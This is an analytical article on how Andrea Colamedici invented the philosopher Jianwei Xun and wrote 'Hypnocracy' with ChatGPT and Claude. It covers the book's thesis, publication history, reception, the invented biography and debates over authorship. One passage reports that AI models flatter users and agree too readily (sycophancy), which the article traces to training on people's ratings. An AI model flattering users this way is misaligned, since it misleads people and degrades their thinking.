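# How Andrea Colamedici Invented the Philosopher Jianwei Xun and Wrote "Hypnocracy" with AI

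## The book, its publisher and its supposed author

"Hypnocracy" (in full, *Ipnocrazia. Trump, Musk e la nuova architettura della realtà*) is a philosophical essay about how power manipulates what people perceive. The Italian publishing house Tlon published it under the name of Jianwei Xun, supposedly a young philosopher born in Hong Kong and living in Berlin. Andrea Colamedici, an Italian essayist who co-founded Tlon and was credited as the book's translator, invented Xun and wrote the text with the AI programs ChatGPT and Claude. The Italian magazine L'Espresso reported on 4 April 2025 that Xun was an invention. According to Le Grand Continent's *Vivons-nous à l'ère de l'hypnocratie ?* (2025), published that June, a French journal that had printed an essay by Xun ran an interview the same day as the L'Espresso report, in which "Xun" explained that the name stood for a dialogue between Colamedici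 and the two programs.

### Colamedici, Tlon and the language models

Colamedici, born in Rome in 1987 according to the Argentine newspaper El Cronista, is an essayist, publisher and teacher. Maura Gancitano told Pugno (2024), in *Interview with Andrea Colamedici and Maura Gancitano (Tlon Editions)*, that she founded Tlon with him and Nicola Bonimelli in 2015 to show that philosophy need not be boring or abstract. Colamedici has described Tlon as an attempt to recover philosophy's original method, dialogue and human encounter. In a report for El País, *Jianwei Xun, the supposed philosopher behind the hypnocracy theory, does not exist*, Limón (2025) drily contrasts that description with the making of this book through dialogue with a machine. Colamedici and Gancitano also teach a course called Prompt Thinking at the European Institute of Design in Rome (a prompt is the question or instruction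 a user gives an AI program). He mentions the course in a postscript to Xun's *Trump Is the Greatest Hypnotist of Our Time* (2026), which the magazine The Walrus published as an extract from the English edition.

Readers who have never heard of an author usually rely on the publisher to know that the author is real, but Colamedici, who invented Xun, helped to run the book's publisher, Tlon. Tlon placed the book in a series called Hrönir. Both words appear in Jorge Luis Borges's story "Tlön, Uqbar, Orbis Tertius", in which a secret society makes up a planet and objects from it begin to turn up in the real world. In the story, hrönir are things that come into existence because somebody expects to find them.

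OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on language models, programs that have learned from very large amounts of text which words tend to follow which. A language model answers a prompt piece by piece, fitting each piece to what came before. Depending on the request, the same program will defend a thesis, attack it or rewrite it in another style, and what it writes can be fluent but false. Both were ordinary consumer tools, and Capra (2026), in *Daoism, Heidegger, and AI*, notes that ChatGPT already had 100 million users by January 2023. Capra also cites research from that year in which even experienced linguists could not reliably tell machine text from human text, which makes it less surprising that early readers of "Hypnocracy" suspected nothing.

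### What the book argues

Colamedici told El Cronista that he had wanted a name for a new kind of political domination, and that he avoided "fascism" because the word is so common that people say it and stop thinking. He settled on "hypnocracy", meaning a regime that governs by multiplying narratives and steering attention instead of suppressing truth. The book claims that such a regime does not need to control bodies or forbid thoughts because it keeps people in a permanent "functional trance", an altered state in which they go on working, scrolling and arguing with their critical faculties dulled. According to the book, social platforms induce this trance, and their real product is suggestion, with advertising and data secondary. As a result, it argues, the public no longer shares a world. When one group sees a peaceful protest and another sees a riot, Xun insists that they inhabit separate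 "reality systems", each with its own evidence and experts, rather than interpreting one event differently.

The book calls Donald Trump and Elon Musk the "priests" of this order, and they work by opposite methods. Trump repeats words until they lose their meaning and keep only their emotional charge. Musk fills the imagination with utopian promises that he will never fulfil, which keeps his audience in constant anticipation. Platforms use the same technique, which the book calls "algorithmic edging", when they keep promising satisfaction and putting it off. Both men also conjure up dangers and then offer themselves as the rescue, Trump with imaginary invasions and Musk with an AI apocalypse. Criticism does not hurt them, because their followers take every unmasking as proof of authenticity and their opponents, forced to react, stay under the same spell. The book is not mainly about the two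 men, despite the prominence of their names on the cover. Sereno, reviewing the Spanish edition in the Seville journal *Thémata*, observed that Trump appears only in brief mentions and that the real subject is the architecture of algorithms behind such figures.

The book argues that artificial intelligence perfects the regime, because a language model can produce any number of plausible, mutually contradictory accounts that only have to be coherent, not correct. It holds that knowing one is talking to a machine deepens the spell, a condition it calls "meta-trance". It also argues that fact-checking fails because it treats people as misinformed when they are living in another reality, so each correction hardens them. The book supports this last point with the examples of QAnon and the COVID-19 pandemic but cites no studies. Because it considers waking from the trance impossible, its second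 half recommends staying lucid inside it and using forms of "invisible resistance" that platforms cannot read. According to Mammini and Giaccone's (2026) review in the Italian journal *Ipnosi*, one of the book's models is Luther Blissett, a name that Italian activists shared in the 1990s as cover for cultural protests. That example looks like a hint now that Xun, too, has been revealed as an invention, in April 2025.

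An early chapter of "Hypnocracy" describes an experiment that never took place. In it, researchers at the Freie Universität Berlin invent a Japanese academic, Hiroshi Tanaka, and publish a book on media manipulation in his name, written partly with AI. Critics then review the book and scholars cite it. In the postscript to Xun, Colamedici calls Tanaka "the avatar of an avatar" and says "Hypnocracy" itself is the real Berlin experiment.

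The thesis's novelty seems to lie mostly in the word "hypnocracy" and in the application to Trump, Musk and AI. *Authored Intelligence* (Cooley, 2025) places the thesis in a line of many precursors, including Jean Baudrillard's *Simulacra and Simulation* (1981). The philosopher Felice Cimatti, who believed that Xun was real, had already called it not properly original in *Svegliarsi dall'Ipnocrazia* (2025). He considered it in many respects a postmodern version of Herbert Marcuse's *One-Dimensional Man*, with Plato's cave as a more distant influence. Mammini and Giaccone admired the vocabulary but thought the theory so all-embracing that it seemed dogmatic, and they doubted whether many people have the self-awareness that its forms of resistance require.

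### When the book came out

Sources differ by a year on when the book was published. Tlon's *Hypnocracy* (2025), the publisher's web page about the affair, gives January 2024. Capra gives January 2025, and El Cronista reports that the book reached Italian bookshops on 15 January 2025.

Tlon's own page gives inconsistent dates. Its heading reads "Edizioni Tlon — 2025", but it lists the book's year as 2024 and places the first wave of international attention in "Spring 2024", a year before any press coverage that can be dated. Other evidence also counts against January 2024. The persona's website, which Limón quoted after the exposure, dated Xun's emergence to late 2024. Cimatti cited the book as "Tlon, 2025", as did *Abbiamo letto Ipnocrazia di Jianwei Xun* (2025), a review in the Italian magazine MOW that also described Xun as making a debut "this year". In the English version of the book,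 the Berlin experiment begins in December 2023 and runs for six months, so a book on sale in January 2024 could hardly have described it as finished. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the experiment is fictional and Colamedici may have revised the passage for the translation.

January 2025 is therefore the much better supported publication date. Only El Cronista gives the exact day, and it interviewed Colamedici, so it may have got the date from him. Mammini and Giaccone also cite the book as "Tlon, Roma, 2024", so that year is not just a slip on one web page. Tlon may have printed the book at the end of 2024 and sold it from January, which would explain both years, but this is a guess. If the book came out in January 2025, less than three months passed between publication and exposure.

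| Date (2025) | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 15 January | "Hypnocracy" reaches Italian bookshops | El Cronista |
| 14 February | A round table in Cannes takes up the concept | Limón |
| 28 February | Cimatti's review appears on the website Doppiozero | Cimatti |
| 26 March | El País publishes an article that draws on the book | Limón |
| 4 April | L'Espresso reports that Xun does not exist | El Cronista |
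| 7 April | El País reports the invention and the removal of its own article | Limón |

### Copies and translations

Colamedici told the Argentine newspaper La Nación in April 2025 that the first printing of "Hypnocracy" was 70 numbered copies and that he had had no particular commercial aim. El Cronista reports three reprints within a month but does not give their size, and after a first run of 70 they need not mean many books. Capra calls "Hypnocracy" an immediate bestseller without giving a number. *Jianwei Xun*, a May 2025 post on the linguistics blog Language Log, put sales at "thousands of copies", which would be a good result for a philosophical essay from a small publisher but well below what "bestseller" usually suggests.

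The release dates mostly rule out that foreign readers bought the book in good faith, although several accounts imply this by treating the translations as part of its early success. Limón found that the Barcelona publisher Rosamerón was still taking advance orders for the Spanish edition when L'Espresso published its report, and the bookseller momox (2025) lists that edition's release as 30 April. Sutherland House released the English edition on 28 October, according to Apple Books' *Hypnocracy* (2025). Its buyers could learn of AI's role from the publisher's page, Sutherland House's *Hypnocracy*, which describes Xun as a philosopher and media theorist and then says that his thought came out of a confrontation between human and artificial intelligence.

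It is less clear whether the French publisher, Philosophie Magazine Éditeur, knew how Colamedici had made the book when it bought the rights. It had the book by the time he spoke to La Nación. According to a library summary of *L'IA est un outil d'une puissance extraordinaire pour construire des concepts* (Lacroix, 2025), an interview in Philosophie Magazine's May issue, the magazine bought the French rights because the book's origin and its reception had both astonished the editors. If so, the editors already knew how the book had been made, and the invention was part of its appeal. Colamedici told El Cronista that he had finished a second book under Xun's name, a "critique of generative reason", for publication in Italy at the end of February 2026.

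### Readers before the exposure

The best-documented public presentation of hypnocracy took place in Cannes on 14 February 2025, a month after the book came out. Gianluca Misuraca, vice president of technology diplomacy at the organisation Inspiring Futures, introduced the concept at a round table on how AI was disrupting digital governance, and specialists in AI policy treated it as a serious contribution. By the end of March, El País had published an article on the debate that used passages from the book and reflections by another participant, the researcher Cecilia Danesi of the Pontifical University of Salamanca. Limón reported that El País later took the article down.

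In France, Le Figaro interviewed Xun, and the book drew interest in political circles, according to El Cronista. Le Grand Continent published a twenty-page essay by Xun on hypnocracy as "the empire of fantasies" in its printed volume on war and territory in the age of AI (pages 23 to 42).

Other signs of the book's success come from people with a stake in the story. Emilio Carelli, the director of L'Espresso, wrote that academics at the Paris business school HEC had cited the book in scientific articles, but the passage Limón quotes does not identify any. Colamedici told La Nación that political commentators had begun to use "hypnocracy" to interpret deepfakes and the communication strategies of Trump, Giorgia Meloni and Javier Milei, and that the word had entered the French Wiktionary, which anyone can edit. Tlon says that The New York Times, Le Monde and the American edition of Wired discussed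 the book's theses before L'Espresso's report. Yet the headlines Tlon lists from those three publications all concern the invented author or the hidden use of AI, which suggests that their interest was in the hoax.

Cimatti's warm review shows most closely how an informed reader took the book while Xun still seemed real. Tired of laments about technology, he welcomed an author who did not complain, and he called the book honest and direct. He also used Xun's supposed origins to explain it. He suggested that thinkers from the East can discover with candour things that the West found millennia ago and forgot. The epilogue, which Colamedici, an Italian, had written with two American AI programs, treats altered states of consciousness as possible gateways to new experience. Cimatti saw in it the mark of a culture that had never passed through Descartes's split between mind and world.

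Five weeks before L'Espresso's report, Cimatti had searched the internet for the Berlin experiment and found no trace of it, of Marcus Heidemann, the researcher said to have led it, or of the philosopher Hiroshi Tanaka. He also noticed that the book has no bibliography. But he took the missing experiment as a game that Xun, who was also invented, was playing with readers, a way of asking them not to believe the book's own theses, and he searched no further.

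## Colamedici's account of writing with ChatGPT and Claude

Colamedici described the writing in detail to La Nación about a week after L'Espresso's report. He said he had worked mainly with Claude and ChatGPT, and he called the work a maieutic dialogue. "Maieutic" comes from the Greek word for midwifery. In Plato's *Theaetetus*, Socrates compares himself to a midwife because he has no wisdom of his own to offer. He only helps other people bring out their ideas and tests whether the ideas are sound.

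### The procedure

Colamedici told La Nación that he began without the models, by continuing reflections on the present day from his earlier books. He did not say which books. One may be a cultural history of artificial intelligence that he wrote with Simone Arcagni, because the second book signed by Xun mentions it in an account of how the experiment began.

He then submitted these reflections to the models and held long conversations with both, asking them above all to question his claims. In *El filósofo que inventó un autor bestseller con IA*, an early 2026 interview with El Cronista, he used stronger language, saying he asked the programs to break his concepts, tear his ideas apart and outdo him. He also dismantled the positions that the two models produced in response to each other. He told La Nación that this led to a constant debate between the technologies and himself, which he calls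 a "contrastive" use of AI.

In ordinary use, neither ChatGPT nor Claude has access to what the other writes, so Colamedici presumably copied text between them, although he does not describe doing so. If he did, he was already editing before he had a manuscript, because he chose which objections to pass on. According to a post on a Rotterdam School of Management course blog, which draws on press interviews, he asked for deeper analysis where an answer seemed thin and spoke of a "fertile conflict" between the programs.

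Colamedici says least about the last step, deciding what to keep and turning it into a book. La Nación's introduction to the interview says that he "orchestrated and edited" the text together with the programs. In the interview, he instead described how hard it was to produce a consistent style and to inhabit an author he calls "monstrous", who was not supposed to be merely the sum of different intelligences. He also said he hoped to develop more structured and rigorous "co-cognition protocols" for other researchers and artists, which suggests that the procedure for "Hypnocracy" was fairly loose.

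### One round, as an illustration

The following round of questions and answers is an invented example that applies Colamedici's procedure to the book's claim that fact-checking only hardens people who live in another reality. There is no evidence that he had this exchange.

1. Colamedici writes a paragraph that states the claim in his own words.
2. He gives the paragraph to both models and asks each for its weakest point, not for better wording.
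3. ChatGPT replies that the claim needs evidence, since some people do change their minds when somebody corrects them. Claude replies that the paragraph undermines itself: if nobody can correct people from outside their reality, the book cannot do so either.
4. He pastes ChatGPT's objection into the conversation with Claude and asks for the best defence of his paragraph. The answer draws a distinction. A voter can accept that a politician's figure was false and go on trusting the politician, so a correction can succeed and still change nothing that matters politically.
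5. Colamedici decides. He can give up the word "hardens" and build the paragraph on the distinction, or he can judge that a polemical essay needs the stronger sentence and leave it as it was.

The distinction in step 4 would be hard to attribute to either Colamedici or Claude alone. Claude produced the words, but only because Colamedici had asked for an objection to his claim and then for a defence against it. He told La Nación something similar, that insights had emerged which he could no longer attribute to either himself or the AI. The published book keeps the strong version of the claim and cites no studies for it, so if Colamedici ever held a round like this one on fact-checking, he did not act on the request for evidence.

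### Why he used AI, and "Prompt Thinking"

Colamedici's reasons for using AI are partly those of a teacher. He has pointed to students who copy from ChatGPT and has warned of "cognitive apathy", the habit of letting a program do one's thinking. He told La Nación that people who use AI badly can lose their bearings and hand over the exercise of thought, the most important thing they have, to a machine. He wanted to argue for using AI in a way that enriches thinking rather than for abstaining, and said that intellectuals have the opportunity, even the duty, to engage with these technologies, with extreme care. He is not enthusiastic about the companies, and in the same interview he called the tools predatory and said that they could stupefy the masses with an illusion of knowledge.

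Colamedici complains that in ordinary use the programs agree too readily. He told El Cronista that an AI always tells users they are right because it treats them as customers to be pampered, and that this is "the opposite of thinking". The newspaper reports that he calls this "psicofansia", which it explains as a coinage about the need for psychological confirmation. The word closely resembles "sycophancy", AI researchers' usual term for a model's tendency to flatter users and go along with their opinions. The problem he describes is real, because developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to rate agreement highly.

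El Cronista reports that Colamedici noticed the harm while he was writing and developed his method in response. In La Nación, he seems to have wanted to promote a better use of AI from the start. Both may be true, since he could have started with that aim and learned while writing how much he had to push the models before they disagreed with him.

He calls the general practice "prompt thinking", which means using prompts to test and extend one's own thinking instead of to obtain finished text. *Prompt Thinking: A Critique of Generative Reason* (Xun, 2026) presents the practice in six chapters and 162 pages. Part I, "Thinking with Machines", begins with "Fragments on Machines", then covers the "Hypnocracy" experiment and the foundations of the method. Part II, "Voices of Generative Intelligence", has chapters on ChatGPT as "the Dying Animal", on the Chinese model DeepSeek paired with Karl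 Marx, and on Claude.

Polity Press's description of *Prompt Thinking* (2026) presents conscious dialogue with AI as a "third way" between treating it as a saviour and treating it as a threat, one that can yield unexpected insights while preserving intellectual autonomy. This is close to what Colamedici told La Nación, but in that interview he was explaining how he had made one book, whereas the description recommends the practice to everybody and presents "Hypnocracy" as the experiment from which it arose. Colamedici now has a course and a second book that depend on the method having worked, which is a reason to look for evidence beyond his own account.

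The German bookseller Schweitzer dates the English hardback of Xun's book to 20 February 2026, while another bookseller, Late Knight Books, dates it to 28 April. Both list the same ISBN, so the later date may be for its release in another country. Polity's e-book came out on 13 April.

### Who did what

Together, the two Argentine interviews make clear who did some of the work, but not the rest. They are least clear about the parts that matter most to the question of authorship.

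| Task | Who did it, according to Colamedici | Interview | What he leaves unsaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting ideas | Colamedici, continuing reflections from his earlier books | La Nación | Which books and which ideas |
| Objections | Both models, at his request; he also challenged their positions | La Nación, El Cronista | Which objections changed the text |
| New concepts | Neither side alone; the word "hypnocracy" emerged from the dialogue | La Nación, El Cronista | In whose message a concept first appeared |
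| Drafting of sentences | A human and artificial intelligences "together" | El Cronista | Which passages, and how much of the whole |
| Consistent style | Not assigned; he names it as a main difficulty | La Nación | Whether he or a model evened out the prose |
| Final selection | Not described | Neither | Who made the last cuts and approved the text |

RSM's post contains the only figure for how much of the text AI wrote. It reports Colamedici's estimate that AI generated about 40% of the early drafts, which he then curated, merged and refined. The post gives no source for the estimate, and neither Argentine interview contains it. Even if the estimate is his, it doesn't show how much of the printed book AI wrote, because that depends on what he cut and rewrote.

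### Accounts that do not match

Colamedici told the news site Decrypt that AI did not write the book and that the models "served as interlocutors". El Cronista reports his view that AI did not write the whole book and describes a process of co-creation. He told the newspaper that trying to write a book with AI produces rubbish, but that the programs are extraordinary when an author shows them something already written and asks what does not work. Yet when El Cronista asked who had written "Hypnocracy", he answered "Jianwei Xun" and said that a human and artificial intelligences had written it together, which suggests that the models did more than comment on drafts.

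WIRED gives the models an even larger role, reporting that AI generated concepts and then critiqued them. In La Nación, Colamedici brings the ideas and the models attack them. The two versions are compatible if WIRED describes later rounds, when the models' suggestions had become part of the material. Colamedici's other statements support that reading. Lacroix headlined the interview in Philosophie Magazine with a quotation that calls AI an extraordinarily powerful tool for constructing concepts. Colamedici also told El Cronista that the book's central term came out of the exchanges, and that he could not say whether it was his or the machine's.

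If so, "maieutic" is not quite the right word, because a Socratic midwife contributes no ideas and these programs apparently did. MOW's *Truffa o genialata*, an Italian commentary that defends the project, also doubts the word, but for nearly the opposite reason. It holds that Colamedici wrote the pamphlet and AI merely helped. It compares the exchange to a dialogue with a mirror whose reflection came back slightly distorted and probably more encyclopaedic than the original.

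The number of people involved is also unclear. Capra attributes the book to an interaction between AI and "a collective of participants" led by Colamedici, and Mammini and Giaccone (2026), in *Recensioni*, also describe a collective under his direction. In La Nación, Colamedici called Xun a collective name for "human and artificial intelligences", with "human" in the plural. But the statement Le Grand Continent published on the day of the exposure names a single human intelligence, Colamedici, and he spoke of "a human" to El Cronista. MOW mentions people who helped him with the project but doesn't say whether they worked on the text. They may have helped only with the invented author. Some writers may also have taken "collective" to mean several people when Colamedici meant himself and two programs.

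Other descriptions leave Colamedici out almost entirely. On its page for *Prompt Thinking*, the bookseller laFeltrinelli says the publisher revealed that AI had written "Hypnocracy", and calls Xun the first declared case of a "non-human" author in Italian publishing. Two months after printing Colamedici's name, Le Grand Continent invited the public to discuss "the absence of a human author" behind the concept. Colamedici rejects this view. He told La Nación that Xun is not a philosopher generated by AI, because such a philosopher could only recombine patterns from existing texts and would have no root in lived experience. Polity's description gives AI the smallest role, saying only that Xun's first book "was written with the assistance of AI".

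Colamedici consistently says that he started from his own material, used both models at length, asked them for criticism, and cannot separate their contribution to the finished text from his own. His answers vary on whether the models also wrote any of the book's prose, and if so, how much.

### What only the prompts and drafts could show

Neither La Nación nor El Cronista prints any prompts, drafts or conversation logs, and Colamedici does not appear to have published any elsewhere. He does not tell either newspaper how long the writing took or which versions of the models he used. A note in Purple Magazine, beside an essay signed by Xun, dates his creation to 2024, which would leave at most about a year before the book went on sale.

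Without such material, outsiders have little beyond Colamedici's testimony. It is good evidence that he used AI substantially, since admitting this did some damage to his credibility as a publisher, but poor evidence of how much he and the AI each contributed. He has an interest in claiming a large human share, because many readers would dismiss a book written by a machine, and also a large machine share, because without it Xun would be an ordinary pseudonym. Describing the text as belonging to neither side serves both interests. The description may still be true, but nobody else can check it.

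Colamedici could check some of his account by searching his chats for the first appearance of "hypnocracy" to see whether it was in his message or in a reply. ChatGPT and Claude normally save past conversations, so he could do this unless he deleted them or used a mode that does not save them. The search would not fully settle who deserves credit for the concept. A model might have produced the word after he had spent an hour describing power as hypnosis, and most people would then give him much of the credit. He may mean this when he says that the concept emerged "in the relation" between different intelligences, but he could hold that view about credit and still tell readers where the word first appeared.

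Earlier drafts would help more than the conversations. A reader could compare a model's replies with successive versions of a chapter to see which objections led Colamedici to change his mind and which sentences he copied unchanged.

### Capra's objection

Capra makes the sharpest criticism of how the book was made. Capra starts from Martin Heidegger's view that modern technology accustoms people to treating everything as a resource, until they forget that there are other ways to think and live. Capra finds a related warning in the Daoist classic *Zhuangzi*, in which a gardener refuses a labour-saving device for drawing water because scheming machines produce scheming minds. On this reading, the danger is using technology without reflection, and Capra offers "Hypnocracy" as an example, an essay meant to promote critical awareness "without having used any in its composition".

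Capra's charge that Colamedici used AI without critical awareness is wrong if Colamedici's description is even roughly accurate. By his account, he distrusted the program's flattery, so he ordered it to attack his ideas and used a second program to challenge it, which is a critical use of the technology. Capra offers no evidence about how Colamedici worked, and the article's bibliography lists none of the interviews quoted here. The charge seems to rest on the premise, stated a few pages later, that the text is a product of AI's "algorithmic writing", which Colamedici disputes. Near the end of the article, Capra retreats from the charge by attributing the same case to *Gelassenheit*, Heidegger's term for letting go of the urge to master and exploit things, and to "playful experimentation with AI". It is hard to see how Colamedici could have worked that way without any critical awareness.

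A weaker version of the objection is harder to answer. A model that attacks an idea on request is still doing what the user asked, so the attack proves little unless the author is willing to give up the idea. Colamedici does not tell either newspaper of any claim he dropped because of a model's objection. The finished book also gives some reason for doubt. Two programs told to attack the argument should easily have found its thin evidence and the dogmatism that even admiring reviewers saw in it. Perhaps they did, and Colamedici preferred the book as it was. Mammini and Giaccone praise its dense, aphoristic, almost poetic style, but that style leaves little room for the qualifications a good objection would have required.

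## The invented biography and online presence

Tlon first presented Xun's book to the public on 8 December 2024 at Più libri più liberi, Rome's fair for small and medium-sized publishers. The Italian literary website Nazione Indiana published the announcement that day. *IPNOCRAZIA. Trump, Musk e la nuova architettura della realtà* (2024) misspells the author's first name as "Janwei" and includes a translator's note signed by Colamedici. It also gives the release date as 15 January, which supports El Cronista's date and was published before the exposure. The December preview may explain why some sources date the book to 2024.

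### The versions of the biography

Xun's biography appeared in several short versions that differ slightly. Limón quoted the publisher's version, the profile on Academia.edu (a social network where researchers share papers) and the website's later description of how Xun had been introduced.

| Document | Profession | Origin and home | Career |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher's biography (Limón) | Philosopher and media theorist | Not given | "Hypnocracy" is his first book translated into Italian |
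| Translator's note (Nazione Indiana) | Philosopher | Chinese | Very young, yet already compared to famous thinkers |
| Academia.edu profile (Limón) | Cultural analyst and philosopher | Born in Hong Kong | Studied at "Dublin University", then spent years as a consultant |
| Website, looking back (Limón) | Philosopher | Born in Hong Kong, based in Berlin | Not given |

A first book "translated into Italian" suggests earlier books in another language, but the announcement in Nazione Indiana calls "Hypnocracy" Xun's debut. It is also hard to see how a "very young" man had already finished a degree and spent years advising global institutions. Few people would have noticed these inconsistencies, because nobody had a reason to compare the versions while Xun still seemed real.

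The publisher's biography placed Xun's work where critical theory, digital studies and the philosophy of mind meet. This sounds like an academic specialism, but the biography gave no university, earlier title or date that a reader could look up. The Academia.edu profile was more specific but not much easier to check. It mentioned Dublin, which has several universities, but gave no degree or year. The consulting career was the cleverest detail because it explained why a gifted theorist had published so little and made Xun an insider who had shaped "strategic narratives" before he wrote about how they manipulate people. The profile named none of his client institutions, but this would not have seemed odd because consultants often keep their clients confidential.

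Berlin was a plausible home for a young philosopher, and it kept Xun away from Italian bookshops and festivals. Byung-Chul Han, a philosopher born in Seoul, also lives there. He writes short, aphoristic books about digital society and seldom gives interviews. Colamedici made the comparison himself in the translator's note, writing that some considered Xun the heir of Baudrillard and others the heir of Han. He had invented this reputation too, since no such critics could have existed before the first book came out. Even after Xun was exposed as an invention, La Nación introduced him as a supposedly Korean philosopher, perhaps because of his resemblance to Han.

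In the chapter on the imaginary Berlin experiment, Xun lists "people's tendency to autonomously complete incomplete narratives" among its lessons. Xun's own biography left readers much to fill in. Cimatti, who knew little more about him than his birthplace and profession, attributed an Eastern way of thinking to him.

### The translator, the website and the paper

As translator, Colamedici could know the book intimately and speak for it in Italy without anyone wondering why. He could also praise it in terms that would have been absurd coming from its author. In the note he wrote that he had immediately sensed something rare, and that Xun went beyond Baudrillard, Han and other "masters of the apocalypse" by refusing both technological pessimism and nostalgia for an age of objective truth. Cimatti welcomed the same lack of complaint, so the note may have influenced at least one critic's reading,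 although he could easily have formed that view from the text.

The translator credit implied that a foreign original existed. Tlon still states that Colamedici translated the book from English. La Nación reported in April 2025 that an English version already existed, but called it a translation, and Sutherland House's English edition came out only in October. The Walrus's extract from that edition also names Colamedici as translator, so he is credited with translating the book both from English and into English.

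Xun's website offered contact details for interview requests and "event appearances". This made him seem reachable, while whoever managed the contact details could decline requests or answer in writing. Limón also found what he calls a scientific publication under Xun's name on Academia.edu, but gives neither its title nor its subject. Despite the ".edu" in its address, Academia.edu is a company whose users can upload papers that no journal has reviewed, so a profile and a paper there show only that someone opened an account.

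### Interviews in Xun's name

Xun reportedly gave one interview before the exposure, to Le Figaro. El Cronista mentions it briefly, without giving a date or saying whether the newspaper spoke to somebody or exchanged emails. Tlon lists Le Figaro among the publications that discussed the book before L'Espresso's report, but includes no Figaro headline in its long list of press coverage. If the interview took place, Colamedici or somebody working with him must have supplied the answers, possibly with a language model's help. It is not known who did so or whether the journalist suspected anything.

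Le Grand Continent's interview is better documented, but it was published on the day of the exposure to explain the invention. The headline billed it as a conversation with Jianwei Xun about who Jianwei Xun really was. "Xun" replied that he was a *dispositif*, a device or arrangement, and described Colamedici in the third person as the human intelligence involved. The journal's later summary does not identify who wrote these answers. Colamedici gave much the same explanation under his own name to La Nación about a week later, so he is the most likely author of Xun's answers.

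In June 2025 Le Grand Continent announced a public evening that would open with a discussion about writing reality between "Jianwei Xun" and Roberto Saviano, the author of *Gomorra*. Seven other speakers, mostly philosophers and social scientists, would then hold a round table. Everyone involved knew by then that Xun did not exist, and listing him as a speaker continued the performance.

### Why Colamedici invented an author

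Colamedici told La Nación that he wanted to demonstrate in practice, as well as describe in theory, how people build and spread narratives today. The demonstration would be a "meta-experiment" using the tools the book analysed. In the postscript printed in The Walrus, he adds that the plan was to attribute the text to a fictitious author and construct that author's existence using the manipulation methods the book describes.

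The hoax showed that a few lines of biography, a website and a publisher's word were enough to establish a new philosopher among critics and policy specialists. But this is weak support for the book's larger theory of a public in a trance. Trusting a publisher about who wrote a book is reasonable, and many of Xun's readers changed their minds as soon as L'Espresso corrected them. El País removed its article within three days, although "Hypnocracy" argues that corrections only harden people in their separate realities. Colamedici could answer that nobody had built an identity around Xun's existence, as followers of QAnon have around their beliefs. That is fair, but it means the experiment did not test the cases most important to the book's theory.

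In its commentary, MOW accepts that the invention may have some value as a demonstration but says that the book's theses do not depend on it, since other authors have argued the same things under their own names.

Colamedici also defends the persona as art. He told La Nación that some people might see it as deception or forgery, that he had thought for a long time about whether it was legitimate, and that he considered it an "artistic-philosophical intervention" in a long tradition of similar practices. He named no examples in that answer, but the obvious candidate is Luther Blissett, a shared name he had singled out in the translator's note as one of the few virtuous examples in Xun's book. The precedent fits only partly, because anyone could sign as Luther Blissett, while the known texts by Xun all lead back to Colamedici.

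### Why Hong Kong

Colamedici told La Nación that he had to consider what it meant to create a fictitious person with a specific cultural identity, and that he tried to avoid stereotypes by making Xun an intercultural, hybrid figure who reflected the complexity of identities today. Xun's birthplace in Hong Kong, studies in Dublin and home in Berlin fit that description. Colamedici has not said why he chose Hong Kong, but it was convenient because it is a plausible origin for a Chinese thinker who writes in English, and few Italian reviewers would have had acquaintances there to ask.

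Even Colamedici did not maintain the hybrid figure for long. His translator's note calls Xun "the Chinese philosopher", and Tlon's page calls him a young Chinese thinker. The name is also slightly odd, because most Hong Kong families spell their names according to Cantonese pronunciation, while "Jianwei Xun" follows the Mandarin spelling of mainland China. Families who moved from the mainland do use such spellings, so the name is not proof, but it suggests that Colamedici wanted Xun to seem Chinese in general more than from Hong Kong in particular.

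Whatever Colamedici intended, the stereotype appeared in print when Cimatti attributed the book's approach to the candour of thinkers from the East. Colamedici did not write that, but he had created the conditions for it. Philip Anderson raised a different objection in a comment on Language Log. He saw little harm in most pseudonyms, but noted that a name falsely suggesting a minority heritage tends to leave members of that minority feeling exploited, and wrote that a fake Hong Kong philosopher "rings alarm bells". Colamedici's answer about stereotypes does not address this objection, because even a portrait free of clichés can give its maker an identity, and the attention that comes with it, to which he has no claim.

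### The name after the exposure

By 7 April, three days after L'Espresso's report, Xun's website had a new text. Limón quotes its statement that Xun had "emerged in late 2024 as a distributed philosophical entity" from the interaction of human intelligence and AI systems. The text named Colamedici as Xun's creator. It said that Xun had been "initially introduced to the world" as a philosopher from Hong Kong, but not who had introduced him. It also said that Xun's true nature "was revealed in spring 2025" and that this had turned an experiment into "a genuine philosophical event", but it did not mention L'Espresso or say that a journalist had made the discovery. The site still listed contact details for interviews and events.

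Colamedici kept using the name. Purple Magazine published an essay on hypnocracy "by Jianwei Xun" in "The Analog Issue" (autumn/winter 2025), with a note disclosing that Colamedici and language models had created the author. The note's last sentence, about ways of thinking that neither human nor machine could produce alone, nearly repeats one on the website. The extract in The Walrus in January 2026 also carried Xun's byline, with the disclosure at the end, and *Prompt Thinking* came out under the same name. Tlon now credits "Hypnocracy" to "Jianwei Xun / Andrea Colamedici". These publications no longer deceive anyone who reads the notes, so the name now works much like an open pen name.

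### Pseudonym, character or joint author

The rewritten website describes Xun as a case of "distributed authorship", a joint product of human and machine, rather than "a simple pseudonym or fictional character". Victor Mair, a scholar of Chinese at the University of Pennsylvania, also argued that Xun differs from a pseudonym, because the name stands for a "semi-human, semi-machine entity". But in the same Language Log post he called the scheme "preposterous and diabolical", and asked who was morally and legally responsible for the book's consequences and whether anybody had committed fraud.

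Several readers disagreed with Mair in the comments. Peter Taylor pointed out that "collective pseudonym" is an established term and gave the example of Carmen Mola, a Spanish novelist who turned out to be three men when they collected a literary prize in 2021. Mair replied that the use of AI made this case different. Gregory Kusnick thought it didn't. He argued that Colamedici was the author, whatever tools he used to produce the text, because he had created the theory and had said that the book expressed his own beliefs.

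Kusnick's argument is more convincing than Mair's. Mair's view rests on his statement that two AI platforms "authored" the book and that Colamedici contributed the idea, which credits Colamedici with much less than he claims for himself. Mair also raises the question of responsibility, which fairly clearly lies with Colamedici. He decided what to publish, helped to run the company that published it and wrote the note that vouched for its author. ChatGPT and Claude could not have agreed to any of this, and neither can answer for the book or withdraw it.

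Cooley doubts that the question deserves so much attention. The essay draws on Michel Foucault's "What Is an Author?", a lecture from the late 1960s, which defines an author's name by its function. Readers use the name to group texts, decide how to approach them, and establish who owns them and who must answer for them. The name need not refer to a solitary creator. Cooley gives the examples of the film director Spielberg, the novelist Austen and the company Nintendo, whose names all work this way though they conceal some collective work. Cooley also finds the book inconsistent because it describes a world without verifiable points of reference, yet confidently uses the names "Trump" and "Musk" to identify who created that world.

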